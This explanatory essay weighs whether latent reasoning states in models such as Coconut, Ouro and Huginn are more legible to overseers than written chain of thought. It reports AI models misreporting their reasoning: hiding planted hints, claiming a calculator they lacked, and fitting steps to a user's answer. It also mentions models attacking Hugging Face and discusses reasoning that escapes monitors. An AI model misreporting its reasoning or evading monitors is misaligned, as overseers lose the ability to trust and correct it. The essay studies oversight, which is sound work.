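# Could latent reasoning states be more legible than written reasoning?

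## What are written and latent reasoning, and what would make one more legible?

Large language models produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Since 2024, developers have trained many of these models to write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or written reasoning, before they give an answer. An overseer with access to these steps can search them for mistakes, or for signs that the model is heading towards something its operators do not want. Other models use latent reasoning, which means they carry out intermediate steps in *hidden states* (the vectors of numbers that a model holds at each layer and position while it computes) and never turn those steps into text.

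Many people who work on AI oversight prefer written reasoning because they can read it. The argument for latent reasoning is that the hidden states are what the model computed with, whereas written steps are output and aren't guaranteed to describe how the model got its answer. How much this helps an overseer depends on how the model works and on what "legible" means.

### How a text reasoner works

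Nearly every large language model is a transformer. It begins with a vector for each token of the text so far, the token's embedding, and passes these vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things at every position: attention brings in information from earlier positions, and a feedforward step then transforms the vector at that position on its own. What comes out at the top is the last hidden state. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, put the procedure in two equations:

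$$H_t = \mathrm{Transformer}(E_t)$$

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t) = \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$$

Here $E_t$ is the sequence of embeddings up to position $t$, $H_t$ contains the last hidden states at all those positions, and $h_t$ is the last hidden state at position $t$. The matrix $W$ holds one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Multiplying $W$ by $h_t$ scores each token by how well its vector matches the hidden state, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The program draws a token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the stack again. Repeating this cycle, perhaps thousands of times, produces the chain of thought that comes before the answer.

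When a model chooses a token, it discards much of the information in the hidden state behind that choice. GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that much of this research still uses, has a vocabulary of roughly 50,000 tokens, so each choice conveys at most 16 bits. In the smallest version of GPT-2, the hidden state has 768 numbers. The next step uses the chosen token, but through attention it also uses intermediate results the model computed for earlier tokens.

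A model that reasons in text also passes along information that the text doesn't show. At each position and layer, attention computes two vectors from the hidden state, called a key and a value. A later position compares a vector of its own with the earlier keys and takes in a weighted sum of the values. The program keeps the keys and values in a cache because it uses them again for every new token, as Sebastian Raschka explains in a September 2026 article on model architectures. Position 200 therefore has access to both the word at position 150 and what each layer computed there, including information that the choice of word left out. Suppose a model writes "so the total is" and, while producing those words, already computes that the total is 43. The number isn't in the text yet, but the cached keys and values can make it available to later positions.

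That channel is limited because cached values from one layer enter later positions at the same layer, and from there information can only move up the stack. To get from the top back to the bottom, it has to pass through the choice of a token. So in a model with 50 layers, no unbroken chain of hidden operations runs through more than 50 layers, however long the text. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind measure such chains by the longest path through the computation that avoids every "interpretable bottleneck", such as a written token. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* builds on their measure. Text reasoners have some opaque depth by this measure, but latent reasoners can have much more. There are two main ways to build a latent reasoner.

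### Continuous-thought models

The simpler change is to skip the choice of a token. Hao and colleagues, most of them at Meta, did this in a model they named Coconut, short for Chain of Continuous Thought. A special marker after the question switches the model into a latent mode. For a fixed number of steps the program then takes the last hidden state and feeds it straight back as the next input, where the embedding of a word would otherwise go. Each vector fed back in this way is a *latent thought*. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, give a general form that covers Coconut and a related model, CODI:

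$$h_t = F_\theta(E(x), e_{1:t})_{\mathrm{last}}, \qquad e_{t+1} = g(h_t)$$

$F_\theta$ is the transformer, $E(x)$ is the embedded question, and $e_{1:t}$ are the latent thoughts so far. The function $g$ either leaves the hidden state unchanged, as in Coconut, or applies a learned transformation to it. After the last latent thought, the model goes back to producing words.

Both models learn from written solutions. Hao and colleagues first trained Coconut on complete worked answers, then replaced the written steps with latent thoughts in stages, one more step at a time from the beginning. They scored the model only on the remaining text. They point out that this objective rewards latent thoughts for helping to predict the rest of the solution, not for compressing the steps they replaced. Anyone hoping to translate the vectors back into words therefore can't assume that the second latent thought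 means what the second written step meant.

*CODI* (2025) ties the latent steps to the written ones more directly. A teacher task generates the written solution, a student task solves the same problem with latent thoughts, and training pulls the student's hidden state at a key token towards the teacher's. The loss is a weighted sum of the teacher's error on the written solution, the student's error on the answer, and the mismatch between the two hidden states. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes this alignment as a way to encourage the latent steps to inherit the structure of the written ones, though whether they do has to be tested.

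Coconut has had mixed success at solving problems. On ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles that require a search through a network of linked concepts, Hao and colleagues found it more accurate than the same base model trained to write its steps. On elementary mathematics, it generated about a third as many tokens as its competitor but solved fewer problems, 34% against 43% (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Shibo Hao, the first author, suspected that Coconut would have done better if it had learned latent reasoning from the start, instead of being built on a standard pretrained model.

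### Looped models

A *looped model* still generates text one token at a time, but it passes its hidden states through the same block of layers several times before producing each token. Every pass uses the same learned parameters, which is called weight tying. This design goes back to the Universal Transformer of 2018.

Ouro is the plainest recent example. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*, define it as an ordinary stack of layers, $\mathcal{M}$, applied $t$ times over. Written as an update, that is

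$$h^{(0)} = \mathrm{emb}(x), \qquad h^{(t)} = \mathcal{M}(h^{(t-1)}), \qquad p^{(t)} = \mathrm{softmax}(\mathrm{lmhead}(h^{(t)}))$$

where emb is the embedding step and lmhead does the job of the matrix $W$ above. The third equation has consequences for legibility. During training Ouro predicts the next token after every loop, and each of those predictions counts towards the loss, so the state at the end of each pass comes with a trained translation into words. A small additional component, the exit gate, estimates after each loop the probability that the model should stop there. The output comes from the first loop at which the accumulated probability crosses a threshold. (Raschka notes that the released code runs all four loops regardless and picks an output afterwards.)

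Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built theirs, Huginn, in three parts. *Multimodal Latent Reasoning via Hierarchical Visual Cues Injection* (2026) summarises the design: an opening group of layers (the prelude) runs once, a core block runs $r$ times, and a closing group (the coda) converts the final state into probabilities. With $P$, $R$ and $C$ for the three parts,

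$$e = P(x), \qquad s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad p = C(s_r)$$

The initial state $s_0$ is random noise. Unlike Ouro's stack, Huginn's core block receives the prelude's output $e$ again on every pass, joined to the state from the previous pass. Geiping and colleagues varied the number of loops at random during training, so a user can choose 8, 32 or 64 of them at run time. According to Raschka, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, levels off after about eight loops, while accuracy on school mathematics and programming keeps improving.

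The model reuses the same parameters on each pass, but the computation differs because the block receives a different input. For the same reason, each pass needs its own cache. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) reports that the stored keys and values grow in proportion to the number of loops times the number of layers. The developers of Nanbeige4.2-3B, a looped model from July 2026, tried to make two passes share one cache, and the model got worse. Apparently the second pass stores information that the first does not.

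Looped models such as Huginn and Ouro can also write out a chain of thought, with more hidden computation behind each word. Huginn still depends a lot on writing, since *Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2025) found it considerably better at school mathematics when it wrote out its steps than when it had to rely on the loops. A looped model may keep all the words that a continuous-thought model would take out of the record, and the worry is then how much computation happens between them.

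### Which models reason this way

The latent reasoners whose internals researchers have examined are small. Most studies of Coconut and CODI use GPT-2 or a version of Llama with about a billion parameters, and *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* covers models up to Qwen3-4B, which has four billion. The table shows how far hidden computation runs in some of these models before they have to produce a word.

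| Model | What repeats | Parameters | Layers traversed before a word |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, no latent thoughts | nothing | 0.12 billion | 12 |
| Coconut on GPT-2 small, six latent thoughts | the whole stack, once per thought | 0.12 billion | 84 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | all 22 layers, twice | 3 billion | 44 |
| Huginn at 32 loops | 4 core layers | 3.5 billion | 132 |
| Ouro-Thinking 2.6B | all 48 layers, four times | 2.6 billion | 192 |

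Raschka describes a September 2026 study, *SMELT*, that trained larger looped models, with up to 54 billion parameters outside the embeddings. The study examined the cost of training, so it doesn't show whether anyone could follow what the loops compute.

The evidence about frontier models is less direct. Days before OpenAI released its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026, The Information reported that Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model*, reports that OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the looping to keep the model's reasoning legible. Jakub Pachocki, the company's chief scientist, put the depth of Astra's computation "within a factor of two of GPT-4". About a week later, Raschka considered looping highly likely but officially unconfirmed, and observed that twice as many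 ordinary layers would fit Pachocki's statement equally well. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, a later newsletter article, treats the looping as established. One frontier developer therefore probably deploys a model that loops a modest amount and still writes a chain of thought. None of these accounts describes Astra as feeding latent thoughts back in place of words.

Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors. Understanding AI quotes OpenAI's documentation on a "substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability", and cites an independent test in which Astra's odds of completing a reasoning task without writing anything down were 8.6 times those of the next best model. The loops may not be the cause. Raschka thinks that more capable models need fewer written steps. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki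 and co-authors (2026) found that some architectural changes improve reasoning without written steps, but so does a base model that predicts text better. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can also increase a model's control over what its chain of thought contains. They expect monitoring through written reasoning to become harder as models grow more intelligent.

### What legibility consists of

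Monitorability, as defined in that study, is an overseer's ability to identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. *Legibility*, which is broader, is how well an overseer can learn from a record of reasoning what the model computed. It has three parts, and a record can have some without the others.

*Readability* is how easily a person or another model can get a meaning from the record. *Faithfulness* is how far the reasons in the record are the ones that produced the answer. *Testability* is whether someone can change part of the record and check whether behaviour changes as their interpretation predicts.

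Suppose a model is asked how many eggs are whole after someone packs four boxes of 12 and then breaks five. It writes "4 × 12 = 48, and 48 − 5 = 43", and answers 43. This record is easy to read. But if the same puzzle occurred many times in the training data and the model produced 43 from memory, the record is unfaithful, and reading it more carefully will not reveal this because the arithmetic is correct. An overseer might detect it by changing 48 to 58 and letting the model continue. If the model uses the written product to reach its answer, the answer should become 53. If it still answers 43, the written step probably did not affect the answer, although the model may also have gone back to the question and multiplied again.

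A continuous-thought model built on GPT-2 could be given the same problem, with two latent thoughts in place of the two written steps. Its record would be 1,536 numbers. If the answer depends on them, they are faithful, but only in the fairly trivial sense that they helped produce it. They are unreadable, and they can't be properly tested until someone works out what they mean. Anyone can overwrite the numbers and see the answer change, but nobody can predict a change to 53 without knowing which pattern of numbers stands for 58.

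Researchers get these readings mainly with two tools. A *probe* is a small classifier trained to predict some fact from a hidden state. To look for the 48, researchers could collect hidden states from thousands of similar problems, label each with the correct product, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. *Vocabulary projection*, also called the logit lens, needs no training. It applies the model's own output step, $\mathrm{softmax}(W h)$, to a hidden state that the model doesn't use to produce a word, and lists the tokens that match best. Hao and colleagues note that it can be applied to Coconut's latent thoughts, even though the model does not use them to choose words. *Latent Chain-of-Thought* tests two versions on Huginn, the plain projection and a variant that first runs the state through the coda.

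Either tool raises the question of faithfulness again, this time about the tool's output. Once a probe has decoded a vector as "48", the overseer relies on the probe's output, which can be wrong about the model. Aswal and colleagues stress the difference between information that is present in a hidden state and information that the model uses. A probe may find the product in a vector that plays no part in the answer.

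### The case for latent states, and the usual objection

There are three arguments that latent reasoning could be more legible. The first, from faithfulness, is that hidden states are the computation itself, so they cannot misrepresent it as written reasoning sometimes does. The second, from testability, is that an overseer with access to hidden states can change them, for instance by copying a state from one run into another (activation patching), and measure what each contributes to the answer. The third, from weight tying, is that if a model repeats one block of layers, a single *circuit* (the set of components that together carry out an identified piece of computation) may be enough to explain every step. Zhu and colleagues make a faithfulness claim for Ouro, saying that its successive loops are better aligned with its final answers than a written chain of thought is.

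However, latent reasoning takes away the written text, which Aswal and colleagues call the primary artifact available for oversight, even though they accept that it has well-known problems of faithfulness. According to TNW (2026), around forty researchers from OpenAI, Google and elsewhere published a position paper in July 2025 in which they called the chance to monitor written reasoning new and fragile. After OpenAI's models attacked the company Hugging Face in July 2026, reading the chains of thought was one of the only ways investigators could piece together what had happened, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn. Several experts Kahn spoke to worried less about Astra itself than that other developers might follow its precedent with much deeper loops.

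Written reasoning can give a monitor a lot of useful information even if it sometimes misstates what led to the model's answer. An overseer who gives up that text needs a working replacement. For latent states, that would have to be mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer a network's internal computation. According to Understanding AI, this research has produced insights into how models work but so far few practical techniques for supervising what they do.

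## Do hidden states close the gap between stated and used reasons?

The faithfulness argument for latent reasoning holds that hidden states leave no gap between the reasons a record gives and the reasons a model used. It has three premises:

1. Written reasoning is output, and output can differ from what caused the answer.
2. The hidden states that lead to an answer are among its causes.
3. A cause can't misreport itself, because it doesn't report anything.

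If all three hold, hidden states can't misreport a model's reasons, because they don't report anything. But an overseer has to interpret them to learn those reasons, and the interpretation can be wrong.

### How often written reasons leave out a cause

Researchers can check whether a model's written reasoning mentions an influence on its answer only if they already know of that influence, so hint experiments plant one. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 498 multiple-choice questions to 12 reasoning models with publicly available weights. Each model answered every question once without a hint, then again with hints that pointed to a wrong answer. One hint cited a Stanford professor who favoured that answer, and another claimed that the model had chosen it in an earlier conversation. If the model switched to the hinted answer, Young counted the hint as an influence and had another model, Claude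 Sonnet 4, judge whether the written reasoning acknowledged it.

Written hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models. It was 79.4% for hints that offered an answer obtained through unauthorised access and 35.5% for hints that appealed to the model's own earlier answer.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) provides a second kind of evidence by tracing how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 internally. Two paths work in parallel. One estimates the rough size of the sum, the other works out its last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the 6 and the 9, carrying the one, and then adding the tens. The model probably learned to describe addition from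 text that people wrote, and learned to do addition separately, through whatever reduced its errors in training.

The model gave that account after answering, so it isn't a chain of thought in the usual sense. Lindsey and colleagues also examined reasoning written before an answer. When asked for the cosine of 23423, which it can't work out directly, the model claimed to use a calculator, but it had none, and its internal activity suggested a guess. In another version, the user proposed an answer and the model chose intermediate steps that led to it. But when a problem required the square root of 0.64, the written steps matched the internal ones. The faithfulness of the same model's written reasoning can therefore vary from problem to problem.

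### Text that the model has to use

Misleading text is less of a problem when a model has to write to reach its answer. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, tested this in eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. They gave each model 60 graduate-level science questions that it could already answer. A simple hint stated a wrong answer in a block of data next to the question. A complex hint gave the wrong answer as a small calculation, such as (X + D) mod 4, with letters standing for numbers from A = 0. In this example, 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hinted option is C.

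The score was the share of questions on which a model took the hinted answer without acknowledging the hint, minus the share on which it chose that answer when given no hint. With simple hints, the score ranged from 0.03 for two models to 0.38 for GPT-5.5. With complex hints, it fell close to zero for most models and to 0.05 for GPT-5.5. Scott Emmons and colleagues had found the same pattern in Google's Gemini models in 2025. Their explanation was that a model has to write out any calculation it can't do silently, which lets a monitor see it. Dhoot and colleagues accept that models may instead be less inclined to follow a hint once they have to reason about it openly.

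A word in a chain of thought is output, but it also goes back into the model as input, so it can cause the answer just as a latent thought can. Suppose a model writes "48" while solving the egg problem from the previous section and uses that number in the next step. As an input, "48" can't misreport anything. It can mislead only when someone reads it as a description of what the model is doing. The no-gap argument relies on judging written text as a description and hidden states as inputs, which makes hidden states look more faithful than they might if they were also read as descriptions.

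The second premise also needs a qualification, because a model computes many hidden states on the way to an answer, and the answer may not depend on all of them. Some latent thoughts, for example, are unnecessary. Researchers need experiments to establish that a particular vector is one of the causes of the answer.

### The faithfulness test on Ouro

Zhu and colleagues, who developed the looped model Ouro, make the most direct attempt to show that latent reasoning is more faithful than written reasoning. They call a thinking process faithful if it is procedurally correct and causally connected to the final answer. If someone alters the justification, the answer should change accordingly. They argue that Ouro reaches its answer through the hidden states at the end of each loop, and that the trained prediction after each loop faithfully reflects what the model represents at that point.

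Zhu and colleagues could not manipulate the latent reasoning, so instead of running the counterfactual test, they checked whether the model's answer changed from loop to loop. They reasoned that if a process only rationalises an answer chosen at the start, the answer will stay the same throughout, even when the question is ambiguous.

They used Quora Question Pairs, a dataset that asks whether two questions have the same meaning. Many of the pairs are debatable. One pair asks how to prepare for the "Union Public Service Commission" and how to prepare for "civil service", and the dataset counts these as the same question. (The commission runs India's civil service exams.)

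The first measurement used probes. The 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro runs through its 24 layers four times, so Zhu and colleagues numbered the layers from 1 to 96 in order of use. For the second, third and fourth loops, they trained linear probes on the hidden states at each layer up to the end of that loop, to predict the answer the model would give if it stopped after that loop. They scored the probes by ROC AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen "same" pair above a randomly chosen "different" pair. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

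Within each loop, the score rose quickly, so the state contained that loop's answer well before the loop ended. The score partly reset at the start of the next loop. A probe on the last layer of one loop could not reliably predict the answer at the end of the next. If the answer had been fixed from the beginning, the probe should have been able to predict it.

For the second measurement, Zhu and colleagues counted how often different loops gave the same answer on 1,000 question pairs. Loops two and three did so on 551 pairs, and loops two and four on only 361. When they ran the model beyond the four loops it was trained for, each extra loop gave the same answer as the one before it on nearly all the pairs. Their two explanations are that the model never learned to reason recursively past the fourth loop and that the answer may be settling towards a fixed point.

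The baseline was Qwen3-4B, a conventional model from Alibaba. For the version that writes out its reasoning, a simple probe on the scores the model assigns to possible next tokens predicted its eventual answer with an AUC of 0.99. Zhu and colleagues take this to mean that the thinking had almost no effect on the result. For the version that answers without writing out its reasoning, the answer became predictable partway through the layers, as it did within a single Ouro loop. They conclude that Ouro's changing answers are what a faithful latent process should produce, because the model is still deciding as the loops proceed.

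### What a changing answer can show

The probe results are good evidence that Ouro's later loops affect the answer. If the state at the end of loop two doesn't reveal the answer at loop three, loop three helped determine it. This rules out one kind of unfaithfulness, where a model reaches an answer and then performs steps that don't affect it.

The agreement counts are harder to interpret. With two possible labels, loops that had the same overall tendency to answer "same" would agree at least half the time even if their answers to individual pairs were unrelated. Loops two and four agreed on only 36%. Let $p_2$ and $p_4$ be the shares of pairs that each loop labels "same". If the labels are otherwise independent, the expected agreement is

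$$p_2\,p_4 + (1-p_2)(1-p_4)$$

For example, if loop two gave "same" for 90% of pairs and loop four gave it for 30%, they would agree on 34% by chance. So a general shift from "same" towards "different" could produce a figure like the one observed, without the model re-evaluating any particular pair.

Earlier loops are also much less accurate. On MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, the base version of the 1.4-billion-parameter model scores 41% after one loop, 60% after two and 67% after four. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the version trained to write out its reasoning rises from 2% after one loop to 72% after four. An early answer may simply be what the output step produces from an unfinished computation. If so, a change in the answer between loops would reflect further computation rather than the revision of a considered judgement.

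Zhu and colleagues also examine the models at different stages, Ouro partway through its layers and Qwen's reasoning version after a full pass through its layers. Conventional models also compute answers gradually, as the other Qwen version did. A closer comparison would test whether Ouro's state after all four loops, before it writes anything, predicts the answer it gives after writing a chain of thought.

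The choice of task matters too. Deciding whether two short questions mean the same thing takes little calculation, so a four-billion-parameter model can probably do it without writing. If so, its text would have little effect here, and we could infer little from that about problems where the model depends on the text. Dhoot and colleagues measured this dependence as a model's accuracy with a chain of thought minus its accuracy when it must answer immediately. Most of the models they tested depended heavily on writing to multiply numbers of three to five digits, but for Claude Opus 4.8 the difference was at most 0.12. Because this dependence varies with both the model and the task, we can't generalize from a single dataset to all written reasoning.

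The AUC of 0.99 shows that Qwen's eventual answer could be predicted from the model's scores, but the model might still have used the text to reach that answer, and might have answered differently if the text had been different. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) tests these possibilities separately, with one experiment that removes steps to find out whether a model needs them and another that inserts errors to find out whether the text affects what follows. Some text models do commit to answers early, but a probe alone can't establish that the reasoning afterwards had no effect.

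Even a perfect version of the Ouro test would give an overseer little to read, because each loop's output on this task is only a verdict on whether two questions mean the same thing. A record of "different, same, same" shows when the verdict changed but not why. The model might have noticed that the two questions describe the same exam, or it might have responded to the number of words they share, and the record would be the same either way.

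Zhu and colleagues also propose screening the output of early loops for safety problems before the user sees it. This works only if early loops predict the final output well, and they describe the early predictions as strongly aligned with the final ones. Yet their evidence of faithfulness on Quora is that early and late answers disagree. Both could be true on different inputs, since most words in ordinary text are easier to predict than the verdict on an ambiguous pair. But screening would then be least reliable on inputs where the model's answer is still changing between loops, which is where an early warning would be most useful.

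### A hidden state makes no statement

The main objection to the no-gap argument is that a hidden state is a list of numbers the model uses in further calculations, not a claim that can be true or false. To learn a reason from it, an overseer needs an interpretation, such as "this vector represents 48" or "the model is now adding". That interpretation can differ from the computation just as a written explanation can, so latent reasoning moves the gap from the model's explanation to the overseer's interpretation.

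Work on Huginn, the looped model whose opening and closing layers run only once, shows how much the interpretation of hidden states depends on the method used to decode them. BlueDot Impact's *Interpreting Latent Reasoning in the Depth-Recurrent Transformer*, a write-up of a 30-hour research project, asked the model how many cakes a bakery sold if it sold 13 in the morning and 47 in the afternoon. Projecting the hidden states directly into the vocabulary gave nothing interpretable, but passing them through the model's closing layers first gave words such as "adding". The project did not intervene on the states, so "adding" might describe what the model was doing or might just be a word associated with sums.

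The same project tracked the model's answer to 732 + 359 across loops. For the third digit of 1091, the decoded answer was "0" until loop 22 and "9" from loop 23. Each decoded answer has a clear meaning because it's close to what the model would have output if it had stopped at that loop. The author notes that with 16 loops the model would have got the digit wrong. Ouro's predictions after each loop can be read the same way. This is probably the soundest part of the no-gap argument for looped models, since a trained output step can show the model's provisional answer with little interpretation. It doesn't show how the model calculated the digit or why the digit changed.

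The addition study also illustrates the objection. Lindsey and colleagues could tell that Claude 3.5 Haiku misdescribed its method only because they had their own description to compare. They got theirs from a replacement model, a more interpretable network trained to imitate part of the original. It uses 30 million features, artificial neurons that are rarely active and often correspond to a recognisable concept. Where it fails to match the original model, the researchers add uninterpretable "error nodes" to make up the difference. They also copy the original's attention patterns without explaining them.

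They then check their descriptions on the original model, because a description may predict indirect effects that don't exist there, a problem they call "mechanistic unfaithfulness". They estimate that the method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even then it captures only a small fraction of what the model does. Their account of how the model adds is more credible than the model's own, but it is still a description of the computation and could be wrong.

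### Information that is present and information that is used

A hidden state can contain a fact that the model doesn't use, so an interpretation can be wrong even when it decodes the state correctly. If a probe correctly decodes 48 from a latent thought in the egg problem, then some simple function of the vector recovers that number. To show that the model uses it, researchers have to change only the part of the vector that the probe reads and check whether the answer changes to match, as they would after editing a written step.

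Unused information can appear in a probe's output for ordinary reasons. Layers mostly add to the vector they receive, so a fact from the question can persist long after the model has finished using it. A probe can also do some of the computation itself. If the training problems contain only a few combinations of boxes and eggs, the probe may learn which product goes with each combination and output 48 from a state that contains only "four" and "twelve", even if the model never multiplied them.

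For an overseer, this matters most with facts about safety. Zhu and colleagues gave Ouro 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, all beginning with "How to", and plotted the hidden states at the last word of each. With more loops, the two groups moved further apart and the model's responses became less harmful. So the states contain information about harm, which becomes easier to distinguish with more computation. The model may refuse because of that information, or both changes may occur because it processes the question better in general. If the first explanation is wrong, a monitor that relies on it could correctly detect a harmful request and still fail to predict the model's response.

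Intervention is the way to tell these cases apart. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". They suppressed features for Texas that seemed to link Dallas to the answer, and activated features for California that they had found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is the answer expected if the features represent the two states, and a memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not produce it. They also found evidence of a shortcut from Dallas to Austin operating alongside the two-step route, so even a successful intervention may identify only one of several causes. Some replacement features had to be activated more strongly than others, especially those that didn't represent a US state. Interpreting such results requires matched controls, since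 a large enough change to a hidden state may alter the answer whatever the state represents.

### Can better readers close the second gap?

A defender of latent reasoning can accept all this and reply that misreading a hidden state is a more fixable problem than an unfaithful written explanation. Reading the explanation more carefully won't help, because the error is in the text itself. The hidden state still contains whatever the model used, so a better method could recover it. Researchers can also measure how often the current method is wrong and improve it without changing the model.

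The best support for this reply comes from arithmetic. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* describes how three mid-sized models represent numbers along a helix and add them with a "Clock" algorithm. For example, if the digits 0 to 9 are spaced evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, then 6 is at 216 degrees and 9 is at 324. These angles add up to 540 degrees, which is one full turn plus 180. That is the position of 5, the last digit of 15. The researchers used this description to model the outputs of attention and feedforward components and individual neurons, then checked it with causal interventions. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* reports an addition mechanism in Llama 3.1 8B that also works on circular representations. Few people would have guessed these mechanisms from what the models write, and both accounts make testable predictions.

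Such predictions sometimes fail. *What a tiny arithmetic transformer taught me*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identified candidate mechanisms in a small model and then, without changing their descriptions, tested them on data that had not been used to find them. To pass, a mechanism had to produce effects in both directions and leave unrelated digits of the answer unchanged. Some passed, but others that had fitted the original examples well did not. This supports the reply, because the test caught the reader's errors, but it also shows that a wrong interpretation can be convincing until someone tests it.

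However, hint experiments can also measure errors in written reasoning, and they can expose errors in how people or models read it. In Young's study, Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning depended on the hint, which gave an overall acknowledgement rate of 69.7%. A second method searched for key phrases and sent the remaining cases to a panel of three models, which gave 82.6%. For hints that cited a professor, the rates on the same responses were 53.9% with Claude Sonnet 4 and 97.3% with the second method. Much of the difference is probably because a phrase search accepts any mention of the professor, even if the reasoning doesn't depend on the hint. So the distinction between information that is present and information that is used also arises in plain English.

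Written reasoning therefore has two sources of error, the record and the reader, and hidden states have only one. This is a real advantage, but its value depends on how large the errors are. Let $f$ be the probability that a written record contains the reason the model used, $r_{\text{text}}$ the probability that an overseer recognises the reason when it's there, and $r_{\text{latent}}$ the probability that an overseer correctly identifies the reason from hidden states. Latent reasoning comes out ahead only if

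$$r_{\text{latent}} > f \cdot r_{\text{text}}$$

If $f$ is 0.7, close to Young's overall figure, and overseers read text correctly 95% of the time, they have to get the right reason from hidden states in more than 66.5% of cases to do better than with text. These numbers are only illustrative. Young's figure covers planted hints on multiple-choice questions, and the quarter of prompts on which Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight is not an accuracy rate. Still, closing the gap between stated and used reasons doesn't help if misreading hidden states adds more errors than closing the gap removes.

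The hint design could provide a fairer comparison. Researchers could plant a hint in a question for a latent reasoner, select the cases where it changed the answer, and count how often someone reading only the hidden states identified the hint as the cause. A probe trained on examples with and without hints might do very well, but researchers could train it only because they already knew what to look for. A person reading a chain of thought can find a reason nobody had thought to look for, because the model has put it into words. A probe's error rate covers only the facts it was trained to detect, so it can't be used to estimate how many other reasons the probe would miss.

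## Can a reasoning step be read from a single hidden vector?

Latent reasoning is more legible than text only if overseers read hidden states correctly often enough. *Latent reasoning models might be a good thing?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that they might, because continuous-thought models such as Coconut and CODI may pack a whole reasoning step into one vector. Overseers would then have a single vector to interpret, rather than a thought spread over many words that influence each other, as in written reasoning.

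The post's author expects the written reasoning of very capable models to become unreadable anyway, turning into "neuralese", text that works for the model but makes little sense to people. A model uses the same parameters to write its chain of thought and its answer, so training that changes its answers can also change its written reasoning. Latent thoughts already look very different from output words, so training on outputs might affect them less. If so, the choice would be between interpreting several words of neuralese and one vector, and the author thinks the vector would be easier.

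The author also thinks there is about an 80% chance that this main point is false. They concede that a vector that replaces several words may hold many ideas at once. One commenter on the post doubts that these models compress a thought into one vector. iter.ca's *Latent reasoning oracles research notes* makes a similar argument from compression, though the writer still leans towards thinking that latent reasoning is worse for safety.

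Like a written token, each latent thought depends on all the earlier ones. An overseer just has fewer objects to interpret, perhaps six vectors instead of thirty tokens for a school arithmetic problem. What a single vector can reveal depends on what the model stores in it and on whether the model needs its latent thoughts at all.

### Does the model need its latent thoughts?

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) examines versions of Coconut and CODI built on GPT-2 small and on a one-billion-parameter Llama model, all with six latent thoughts. It uses GSM8k-Aug, a set of arithmetic word problems, and two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. The puzzles give rules about invented categories, such as "every dax is a wug", and ask what follows about a named individual.

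An early-stopping test stopped latent reasoning after zero to five thoughts and compared the answer with the one the model gave after all six. It measured how much of its reasoning each model needed before the answer stopped changing. On the logic puzzles, the latent reasoners needed 4% or less on average, so their answer without any latent thoughts was usually the same as their final answer. Comparable text reasoners needed 47% to 98% of their written steps. On arithmetic, the latent reasoners needed 23% to 69% and the text reasoners 91% to 99%.

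In another test, Dilgren and Wiegreffe kept all six positions and removed only what was specific to the problem. They averaged the latent thoughts at each position over many problems, then gave the model these averages in place of its own latent thoughts. Accuracy changed by at most 0.2 percentage points on the logic puzzles but fell by 6 to 32 points on arithmetic.

Yet the GPT-2 version of Coconut scored 98% on ProsQA, against 76% for a version trained to answer immediately. Only Coconut had trained on worked solutions, so that training, rather than the latent thoughts, might explain the difference. To separate the two, Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models that could each answer immediately, after written steps, or after latent thoughts. The table gives their accuracy in percent.

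| Model | ProsQA, immediate | ProsQA, latent | Arithmetic, immediate | Arithmetic, latent | Arithmetic, written |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 94.2 | 94.2 | 22.4 | 22.1 | 41.3 |
| Coconut, Llama | 99.8 | 99.8 | 29.2 | 30.1 | 59.4 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 27.8 | 33.7 | 37.2 |
| CODI, Llama | 96.8 | 96.4 | 36.1 | 33.7 | 53.6 |

On ProsQA, the latent and immediate modes are never more than 0.4 points apart, and the result on PrOntoQA is the same. Coconut's advantage on these puzzles therefore probably comes from training on worked solutions. PrOntoQA may not require logic. Dilgren and Wiegreffe noticed that a solver can get every puzzle right by choosing, at each branch, the category that belongs directly to the most other categories. A model could find that category by counting how often the text mentions each one.

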